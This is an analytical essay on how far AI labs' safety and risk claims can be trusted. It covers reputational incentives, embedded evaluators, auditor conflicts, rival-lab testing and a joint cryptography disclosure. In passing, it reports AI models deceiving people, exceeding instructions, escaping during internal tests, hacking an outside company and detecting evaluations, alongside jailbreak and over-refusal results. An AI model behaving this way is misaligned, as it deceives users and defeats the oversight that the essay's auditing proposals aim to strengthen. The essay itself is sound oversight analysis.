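Labs may also withhold a true warning because they fear that people will call it hype. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, explains how this can happen even when the speaker only wants good decisions. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. Because a racist would also oppose the policy, giving her honest opinion will make the official she advises think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend the policy against her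 own judgment.

In the formal model, the truth is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. An adviser gets a private signal that is usually right and says "0" or "1". A good adviser has the same goals as the decision-maker, while a bad one always wants the decision-maker to act as if the truth were 1. After the decision, everyone learns the truth, the decision-maker updates his belief about the adviser, and they repeat the process with a new question.

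Here "1" can stand for "our model is dangerous". The bad adviser is a hype lab, which wants everyone to think its models are powerful. Suppose that listeners give a lab a 50 percent chance of being honest, that its tests are right 75 percent of the time, and that a hype lab cares equally about both questions. It then warns every time, and Bayes' rule gives these beliefs:

| What the lab says | What turns out to be true | Belief that the lab is honest |
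|---|---|---|
| The model is dangerous | It is dangerous | 0.43 |
| The model is dangerous | It is harmless | 0.20 |
| The model is harmless | Either | 1.00 |

The first row is surprising because people trust the lab less after it gives a correct warning. A hype lab with a dangerous model would certainly have warned, whereas an honest lab might have missed the danger. Morris proves that whenever listeners learn anything from the adviser, saying "1" cannot improve the adviser's reputation, even if "1" turns out to be correct.

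An honest lab that sees signs of danger therefore has to choose between improving the present decision and being trusted more later. With the numbers above and Morris's measure of how bad a mistaken decision is, it always tells the truth unless the later question matters about 12 times as much as the present one. If the later question matters enough, listeners end up learning nothing from either kind of lab. Honest labs start to say "harmless" more often, which makes a warning look even more suspicious. Listeners also pay less attention to "harmless", so a false reassurance does less damage today.

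Morris's result guarantees this complete loss of information only when the present decision matters little compared with later ones. A lab might therefore keep quiet about a moderate hazard so that people will believe it about a catastrophic one. But concern for reputation may also restrain hype labs, and it helps listeners learn which labs are honest. It doesn't always favor silence, either. In *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, Chen and Ishida (2014) find that in some circumstances unbiased experts deliberately take the suspect position to protect their reputations.

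The result depends on everyone suspecting the same bias, but people accuse labs both of exaggerating danger to attract investors and of hiding it to avoid regulation. Morris notes that a good adviser can tell the truth about a yes-or-no question if bad advisers are equally likely to lean either way. If advisers had to report a degree of danger instead, they would shift their reports toward the middle of the scale, so a lab that faced both accusations might call every model "moderately risky".

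Morris's argument also depends on the evidence being a matter of expert judgment. He writes that concern for reputation can support honesty if an adviser can later prove what it saw. The argument applies to the June warning because that warning rested heavily on Anthropic's judgment about where its research was going. It applies much less to claims about the flaws that Mythos Preview found, because Anthropic can show those flaws to anyone once they are fixed.

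Even proof does not always remove the problem. In *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, Orzach (2025) studies advisers who can withhold evidence but can't fake it. If biased advisers are more likely to have such evidence, perhaps because they search harder for it, having it makes an adviser look biased. Suppose that half of all labs are honest, and that 20 percent of honest labs and 40 percent of hype labs find a frightening result. If every lab with such a result publishes it, doing so lowers the perceived probability that a lab is honest from 50 to 33 percent. A lab that cares enough about its reputation will withhold the result, even though nobody would have questioned it. If honest labs searched harder than hype labs, publishing would improve a lab's reputation instead.

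Orzach proposes that the adviser commit itself before it sees the evidence. A lab could announce which tests it was about to run and promise to publish every result. People could then judge the lab by this promise, which a hype lab and an honest lab can both make, and they would learn nothing more about its motives from the results. Orzach notes that researchers can seldom bind themselves in this way, and that a journal or sponsor with access to the data may have to enforce the promise. A lab would also need someone with access to its data to enforce its promise.

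### Doubts about the danger and doubts about the motive

Critics of warnings sometimes argue that there is no danger, and sometimes that the lab had a selfish reason for issuing the warning. Evidence against one argument may not count against the other. Giansiracusa made both arguments about the June warning, while Altman's remark and Serazio's essay concern labs' motives.

Outsiders found substantial support for Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was dangerous. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model improved on earlier ones, and did significantly better in simulated attacks that required many steps. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated, and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting known flaws. Simon Willison, an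 independent software developer, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the limited release seemed justified. But the British tests also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. Rival labs can supply stronger confirmation, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in December 2026 when they jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

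None of this shows why Anthropic issued the warning. If a careful lab and a publicity-seeking lab would be equally likely to announce a proven hazard, the announcement can make outsiders certain of the hazard without changing their belief about which kind of lab made it. The restricted release is better evidence of motive than the warning, because Anthropic gave up sales to the general public. But it kept some of the world's largest companies as prospective customers, and exclusivity can make a product more attractive.

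Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the labs' sincerity. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without ties to companies, in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. He also lists people who gave up money to issue warnings, such as Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and probably forfeited millions of dollars in shares. He adds that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

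Amodei had no AI model to sell in 2013, so his statements from that year can't have been advertisements for one. They are good evidence that he believes AI could be catastrophic, and strong evidence against the theory that labs invented the danger to raise their share prices. But a sincere person can also notice that a warning is good for business, so the statements are weaker evidence about how Anthropic chooses which dangers to publicize, when to publicize them, and which benchmark scores to present alongside them.

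A lab that says its model can break into any browser is also advertising how capable the model is. But when OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people and went beyond its instructions, it described a fault that would worry most customers. A lab interested only in publicity would have much less reason to announce that kind of danger.

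## Outside auditors inside the labs

OpenAI did not publish figures on how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, so outsiders had only the company's description of the fault. An auditor with access to the test records could have checked whether that description was fair. Auditors have usually had much less access, often a few days of testing a model over the internet and some answers from the lab's staff. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let embedded evaluators work inside the company almost as employees do.

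### Whom Anthropic let in

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He wanted governments to require the same of other frontier companies, but Anthropic committed to it without waiting for them.

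The first of these auditors was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on September 18, announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had hacked in July.

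A six-person METR team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's equipment. According to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors can. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, as Boero (2026) also reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require the team to remove some sensitive information.

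Donors fund METR, which takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, though it uses large amounts of free computing time on the labs' models. Anthropic pays Accenture directly to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a shared or government fund, which doesn't exist yet. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, as the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code.

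Anthropic can end the arrangement. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a critical essay written before METR's team started, argues that this makes the comparison with banks misleading. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because the law put them there. Expelling METR would harm Anthropic somewhat, since it made the promise publicly and journalists would ask what the evaluators had found. METR could also leave, and outsiders would probably learn more from a public resignation than from most reports.

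Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, it says, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A lab could keep that pledge, as worded, by giving six people desks and logins or one firm a few days of remote access.

### How much access varies

METR's own engagements since 2025 show how wide that range is.

| Engagement | What METR could use | Control over publication |
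|---|---|---|
| Four labs, February to March 2026 | Their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and non-public evidence | The labs approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, before its release | Ten business days of remote access, and information supplied by Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary |
| One section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it |
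| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can disclose that it redacted |

The four labs in the first row were Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them. METR wrote a private report for each lab, and the labs then approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement. This pilot gave METR comparable access to OpenAI and Google, but only for a month.

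Since then, the two companies' records have diverged. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. In October, METR published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that described new vulnerabilities. This shows that an outsider given access can publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Updates* page lists six reviews or evaluations of Anthropic's work in 2026 and two of OpenAI's, but none devoted to Google DeepMind.

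A lab that admits more evaluators will also collect more published criticism, so readers who simply count the faults would think worst of the most open lab. A reader who applied the unravelling argument would instead ask why a lab with good results had not let anyone confirm them, although Google may have reasons for this that are unrelated to its results.

Labs don't always use the powers that a review's terms give them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions had changed. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers might never have known that it existed. The right to veto therefore makes even the reviews that a lab allows weaker evidence, because readers can't tell how many others it has blocked.

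### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR published its first results from the deeper access on November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. Among other things, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as one sign that a model is "highly capable", and its remaining promises to delay apply to models in that category.

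In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

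Both phrases are true of 1.97, so no outsider could have caught Anthropic in a false statement. But Anthropic had chosen the more reassuring phrase and left out its own doubts. Only someone who could read both versions would have noticed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

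Readers could not check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

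METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. That makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. A trustworthy summary can replace evidence that clearly points one way, but when experts disagree about what the evidence means, a reader who sees only their verdict can't tell how close the decision was.

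### What an audit can and cannot verify

An audit can turn a claim that outsiders can't check into something close to verifiable disclosure. For example, an evaluator who can read Anthropic's schedules and computing logs could tell whether the company postponed pretraining from November to January.

Outside auditing works only if the auditor can both see the records and report on them. The right to disclose redactions is especially easy to undervalue. Suppose that 20 percent of the evidence is unfavorable to a lab, and that the lab redacts all of it, along with the 40 percent of the favorable evidence that contains trade secrets. Readers who don't know about the redactions see only good news. But if the auditor discloses that a particular item was redacted, they can calculate that the probability it is unfavorable is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 38 percent. If the auditor's conclusion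 also takes the redacted items into account, the lab gains much less by hiding bad news, and its claim to be protecting trade secrets becomes easier to believe.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure that risk, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra, who works at METR, therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead of certifying the companies' claims, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could judge the reasoning and find out which evaluators were too friendly to the companies. Six weeks later, METR had to publish its assessment of Anthropic without most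 of its best evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers need a way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The entries in the right-hand column below follow from what each level leaves unchecked.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader still has to trust |
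|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines mainly one system and relies heavily on information from the company | That the company answered truthfully and presented the right system |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company more broadly | That the records are genuine and nothing important is missing |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems, procedures and risks | That the company has not arranged a careful deception |
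| AAL-4 | Can rule out any deception large enough to matter | That the auditor is competent and honest |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet audit at the two highest levels, because the necessary technology and organizations don't exist.

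METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 looks like AAL-1. METR (2026) based it primarily on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and ran only a few tests of its own. The embedded team seems closer to AAL-2, since its members can look things up without asking. It is still a long way from AAL-4, because its six members can't read everything a large company writes, and staff who wanted to hide something could discuss it where the team wouldn't see it.

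Even at AAL-4, readers have to trust the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from jobs in the industry. They would also create a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors, including three from METR, work for organizations that assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. This is a reason to look at how auditors have behaved in other industries, though it doesn't weaken the paper's case for distrusting companies that check themselves.

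### A certificate that says almost nothing

An honest auditor with perfect access may still reveal very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier with no competitors that chooses its fee and how much to disclose.

His argument also applies to labs. Suppose that the quality of labs' safety work is spread evenly between 0 and 1, that each lab knows its own quality, and that the value a lab gets from public trust equals the quality the public believes it has. The certifier can see the true quality. If it publishes exact results and charges a fee of 0.5, only labs above 0.5 will pay, so it collects an average of 0.25 per lab, the most it could earn with any fee.

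The certifier can double its income by publishing only which labs have a certificate. If the public assumes the worst of any lab without one, every lab wants it. When all labs are certified, the public believes that each is average, so a certificate is worth 0.5 and the certifier can charge every lab 0.5. The public then knows no more than before, even though the certifier has seen everything.

If some sellers are so bad that buyers should avoid them altogether, the certifier in Lizzeri's model reveals only whether a seller is good enough to buy from. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

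This model fits a commercial evaluator better than it fits METR, which earns no fees from labs and publishes long reports. Anthropic wrote in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A lab could therefore pay for an evaluation, announce in one sentence that experts had completed it, and benefit from the announcement whatever the experts had found. Redactions could have the same result even if the evaluator wanted to tell the public more.

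### When the client pays

Auditors often reply that they would never risk their reputations for one client. Economists have tested this argument with models of credit rating agencies. Banks paid these agencies to rate the banks' own securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that failed in 2007 and 2008.

A simple calculation shows when the argument holds. Suppose that one lab provides a share *s* of an auditor's expected future income, and that the auditor will lose this share if it writes a harsh report. If it writes a lenient one, there is a chance *p* that someone exposes it, perhaps through a leak, an accident or a rival lab's own tests, and it then loses all its clients. The auditor keeps 1 − *s* of its income by being honest and expects to keep 1 − *p* by being lenient, so leniency pays whenever

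*s* > *p*.

If a lenient report has a 20 percent chance of being exposed, a client that provides 10 percent of the auditor's income can't get one, but a client that provides 40 percent can.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the Raters*, reached a similar conclusion from a full model. Reputation keeps a rating agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, which are hard to assess. If those products become its main business, the agency is sometimes too lenient, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates its ratings, which can damage that reputation.

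By this measure, Accenture appears to depend little on Anthropic. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, about 0.3 percent of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the people who write the reports may depend on the client much more than their company does. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. That was less than 1 percent of the firm's worldwide revenue, but Enron was one of the largest clients of the Houston office that approved its accounts. Faculty may likewise depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, and a damaging report on Claude could hurt that business.

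A lab that can choose which reports to publish can get a favorable opinion even from honest auditors. Suppose each of three auditors independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If a lab hires all three to assess such a model and publishes only the most favorable report, the chance that the published report is clean is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) finds that this kind of shopping matters more for complicated products, because honest opinions about them differ more.

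Competition among evaluators makes it easier for a lab to shop for a favorable report. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) found that a market with two rating agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly. Lizzeri's result differs because his certifiers publish whatever their rules require, while an issuer in the ratings market can suppress a rating it dislikes. More evaluators would therefore help the public only if labs couldn't suppress the evaluators' reports. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement for this reason.

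### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions, but each plant chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the state's environmental regulator. They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system, and the others continued as before.

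For the plants in the new system, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution. The back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass and still look plausible. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement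 didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator had always had the power to punish them, but it had been receiving false reports.

In the calculation above, random assignment and central payment bring *s* close to zero, because an auditor no longer loses its next job by writing a harsh report. Back-checks raise *p*. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants got all of them together.

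Anthropic's arrangements include little of this. It chose its own evaluators and pays one of them. Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government funding, which would match the second Gujarat reform. Random assignment would be harder, because few organizations can evaluate a frontier model and each additional one increases the risk that secrets might leak. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

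Back-checks may be the easiest reform to copy. A government institute could repeat a random tenth of an evaluator's tests at each lab and publish how often the results agreed. A second team would have to be able to repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Back-checks would work for test scores, computing logs and release dates, but much less well for an overall judgment of risk. Gujarat's engineers were measuring the amount of dust in a chimney, which has a correct value, whereas no better instrument can settle a disagreement between two teams about whether a model might try to escape human control.

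### Ten days to find a fault

An evaluator with no conflict of interest can still miss a fault if it has too little time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, evaluators described having days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit.

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a model has a serious fault, and that each day of testing has a 10 percent chance of revealing the fault if it exists. Three days of testing would find an existing fault 27 percent of the time, so a clean report would lower the probability of a fault only from 30 to 24 percent. The probability would be 13 percent after ten clean days and below 0.1 percent after sixty. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested. If that halves the daily chance of finding the fault, the probability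 after ten clean days is still 20 percent. In a press release, the lab could describe all of these clean results with the same words, "outside experts found no serious fault".

Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can start while a model is still in training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organization Apollo Research, wrote on X that a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. The escapes at OpenAI support his view, since they took place before any release.

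### Depending on a lab's goodwill

METR has no fees to lose, but it would lose access. Lawrence Chan, who used to work there, told Axios that because labs let evaluators in voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." He thought this led to short testing windows and limited access. In the calculation above, *s* can stand for the share of METR's future work that depends on one lab's cooperation, which could be large for an organization that studies the most advanced models.

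SE Gyges adds that the two organizations are socially close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. SE Gyges argues that many of those staff would have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. That may be right, but most people with the necessary skills have friends at a frontier lab, and outsiders know about these ties only because METR disclosed them.

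METR's record is better than this argument would predict. In March 2026, it reported new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own monitoring. In May, METR (2026) published its view that one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion, along with an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Anthropic still gave METR wider access in October.

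An evaluator therefore doesn't always lose access after a harsh report. If *q* is the chance that it does, leniency benefits the evaluator only when *q* × *s* is greater than *p*. With *s* at 40 percent and *p* at 20 percent, an evaluator would stay honest as long as it thought the lab was less than 50 percent likely to expel it for a harsh report. A lab that has tolerated several critical reviews can make its next audit more credible, because readers can see that the evaluator had less to fear.

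So far Anthropic has had little to lose by tolerating the criticism. METR said that the company's argument was weak or its wording too reassuring, but in November it still agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. No embedded evaluator has yet published a finding that would require Anthropic to stop training its best model or withdraw it from sale. If one did, Anthropic would have far more to gain by redacting the finding or ending the arrangement, so *q* could be much higher than its conduct in 2026 suggests.

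## Checks by rival labs

A rival lab depends less on the goodwill of the lab it is checking than an auditor does. It can win customers by exposing a fault, and it has the staff and computing power to look for one. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. In December 2026 they jointly announced discoveries in cryptography but kept the details secret.

### What each lab found in the other's models

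In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, as outside developers do. Both labs relaxed some of the safeguards around their models to allow the tests.

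| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a model keeps to its operator's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did best when the two conflicted, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Whether tricks (jailbreaks) get past a model's trained refusals | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Whether a model invents facts | The Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 percent of the time; o3 and o4-mini declined less often but invented more |
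| Whether a model schemes, for example by deceiving people | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Each lab published something flattering about its competitor, against its own commercial interest. OpenAI's praise deserves slightly less weight because its testers wrote the prompts on conflicting instructions while attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused them on Claude, which may have weaknesses that those prompts missed. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models scored worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for these errors, which brought them level, and a less scrupulous rival could have published the uncorrected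 scores.

The Bayes test shows how much each kind of report should change a listener's mind. The chances below are invented, and the listener starts out undecided.

| Rival's report | Chance of this report if it is true | Chance if it is false | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The competitor's model is safer than ours | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| The competitor's model has a serious fault | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
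| We found no serious fault in the competitor's model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A rival lab's accusation is less convincing than its praise because the rival gains from making the accusation. The accusation is still some evidence, because the accused lab can rerun the test and publish the result. A report that finds no faults is the weakest evidence, since a short test can easily miss one.

OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions. Neither lab knew the other's models as well as its own, and the tests deliberately put models in difficult situations, so they did not measure how often the faults occur in ordinary use. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5 before it published the results. Above all, a rival learns nothing about unreleased models by testing released ones, so this kind of exchange could not have exposed a false claim that progress had plateaued or a secret training run.

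Labs that test each other repeatedly may also learn to be lenient. Suppose exposing a rival's fault wins a lab customers worth 3, but the rival retaliates in the next round and the lab loses 5. At a discount factor of 0.9, that loss is equivalent to losing 4.5 today, so the lab does better by keeping quiet.

### How competition can bring out the truth

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, models biased advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie. If the decision-maker treats silence as bad news, one adviser may be enough to bring out the evidence. Competition between advisers helps when the decision-maker is more trusting.

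Suppose a lab has run three equally important safety tests on a model, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The true average is 0.6. An official who knows nothing about the missing tests averages whatever scores he sees. If the lab is his only source, it shows him only the 0.9, and he concludes that the model is very safe. Suppose a rival has the same records and wants him to judge the model harshly. It shows him the 0.1, which lowers his average to 0.5. The lab then gains by showing him the 0.8, which raises his average to the true 0.6.

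The same reasoning works for any set of scores. If the official's conclusion were too favorable to the lab, the rival would gain by showing him all the scores, and if it were too harsh, the lab would. Only the correct conclusion leaves neither side with a reason to show more. The official doesn't need to know what the tests are or which side to distrust.

Checks by rival labs work only if, for every mistake an official might make, someone has the evidence to correct it and gains by doing so. Rival labs often lack the evidence. For example, only OpenAI had the records showing how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived people, so Anthropic could not have corrected a misleading summary of them.

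They may also fail the second part, because labs share some interests. If the rival in the example also wanted to avoid a strict law, it too would show the official only the 0.9. He would reach the same wrong conclusion, but more confidently, because two competitors agreed. Labs can also share an interest in exaggerating. Before their planned share sales, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to convince investors that they were growing fast and assure governments that their models were not too dangerous (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

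Rivals are better at checking comparisons between labs than claims about the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic have opposite interests in whose model is judged to deceive people less, but similar interests in whether AI is judged powerful enough to justify their share prices. On regulation, whether their interests conflict depends on the law. A lab that wants compulsory testing has a reason to publicize faults that a lab opposed to such testing would rather leave alone.

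### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose.

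Some of this was already public. On December 2, three US agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

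A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

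The value of the British confirmation depends on how the NCSC reached it. Suppose a listener gave the weakness a 20 percent chance of being real before December 2, and the American statement was eight times as likely if the weakness was real as if it was not. The statement then raises the listener's belief to 67 percent. If British mathematicians checked the work themselves and their confirmation is just as informative, it raises that belief to 94 percent. If the NCSC mostly relied on the American assessment, its confirmation might be only 1.5 times as likely if the weakness is real, and belief rises to 75 percent. The agencies had been assessing the labs' own reports, so the labs' statement was not a third check.

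The NCSC also had something to gain. Its guidance already set deadlines for moving to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that these deadlines were not optional. But he did not change them, and the most important systems were still due to move by the end of 2030.

Even so, there is little reason to doubt the weaknesses are real. A false alarm about its own country's military networks would seriously harm the NSA, which had the evidence and mathematicians who could check it. The labs are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. But the confirmations support the announcement's other claims to very different degrees.

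| Claim | Who supports it | What could confirm it later |
|---|---|---|
| A new weakness affects cryptography now in use | Both labs, the US agencies and the NCSC | Publication of the attack |
| The labs made their discoveries separately | Both labs | Dated internal records |
| The public faces no immediate threat | Both labs, the US agencies and the NCSC | Continued absence of attacks |
| The US post-quantum standards are unaffected | Both labs | Further attempts by cryptographers to break the standards |

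The second claim has few sources but a good argument in its favor. If only one lab had found anything, it would have had little commercial reason to share the credit with its closest competitor. Each lab therefore made a concession by accepting the other's discovery, though this argument would be weaker if the government had pressed them for a united statement. It is also unclear from the labs' wording whether they found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither discovery confirms the other, though each still shows what AI can do to cryptography.

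The speakers would all have wanted to sound reassuring on the third claim. Bitcoin had plunged that week, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of December 5 as a coordinated effort by the labs and the administration to calm people. The speakers' agreement on the claim is therefore weaker evidence for it than the number of signatures suggests.

That same week, on November 30, Anthropic had announced a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, and independent cryptographers soon judged that it wasn't practical. They could not assess the secret discoveries. Anthropic had also published its methods in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher.

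Some attacks are much easier to check than others. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can check the HAWK attack by running it against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is harder to check because it only makes an attack somewhat faster. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to judge whether the theorem states the right thing.

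A lab could sometimes prove that it had a secret attack, without revealing the method, by breaking a new key created by an outside cryptographer. However, this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would work only if the attack was practical to run. To show that they made their discoveries separately, the labs could have published dated hashes of their notes, as Anthropic did in April for unfixed software flaws, but they mentioned no hashes in their joint statement.

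### Warnings that a rival can almost check

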